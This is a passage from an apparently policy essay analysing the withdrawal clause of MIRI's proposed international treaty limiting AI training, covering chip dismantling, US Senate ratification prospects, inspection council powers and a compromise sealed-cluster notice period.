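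That reasoning assumes that a president withdrawing from the treaty would obey the clause. A president who had concluded that the treaty threatened the country's supreme interests would be unlikely to spend a year dismantling its data centres. He could give notice and refuse to let the agency in. This would break the treaty and give the other members legal grounds to act, but they would be acting against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. A small country would have more reason to fear their response, so the clause would be most effective against countries whose withdrawal mattered least.

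American law would create another obstacle, because private companies own most of the chips and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress would probably have to provide an enormous sum, and a Congress that wanted to leave the treaty could refuse. The United States could avoid this by buying the chips when it joined and retaining ownership, or by keeping them abroad from the start. Either plan would make the original treaty more expensive and harder to pass.

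MIRI's treaty would give the United States a right to leave, but no president could use that right to restore American strength. Senators would dislike this clause for the same reason that China would welcome it. In 1999, even Bill Clinton's promise to be ready to leave the test-ban treaty did not win it enough Senate votes. An opponent of MIRI's treaty could fairly tell voters that the United States would have to disarm before it was allowed to leave.

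Other provisions of the If Anyone Builds It draft would add to their concern. A council of 15 countries would oversee the agency, and a simple majority could order a surprise inspection. China and Russia would have permanent seats, and no member would have a veto. If delay would be dangerous, the agency's director could immediately change the training limit for 30 days, and a majority of the council could then keep the change. A flexible limit makes technical sense because training methods improve quickly, but it would let an international official tighten the rules for American companies without a vote in Congress. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on the council, which might worry senators less.

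The exit clause would therefore almost certainly not win 67 votes in the present Senate. It might have a chance after an AI disaster that convinced both parties that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, particularly if a hawkish president asked for the clause. Senators would then be less afraid of losing the ability to build superintelligence. The clause would also be less necessary while they feared superintelligence itself, because hardly anyone would want to leave the treaty. It would matter most twenty years later, when senators and presidents did not remember the disaster.

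More likely, the Senate would approve a treaty only on condition that American hardware be exempt from the duty to dismantle. China would demand the same exemption, which would leave both countries with a conventional right to withdraw after 12 months.

Negotiators might do better to propose something between the two. A departing state could keep its clusters but leave them sealed and under inspection for a notice period of perhaps two or three years. Senators could tell voters that the country would get everything back. China would know that no large American training run could lawfully begin before that period ended, and inspectors could warn it if one did. That would give Beijing time to prepare or bargain, but it would not stop a determined president from leaving.
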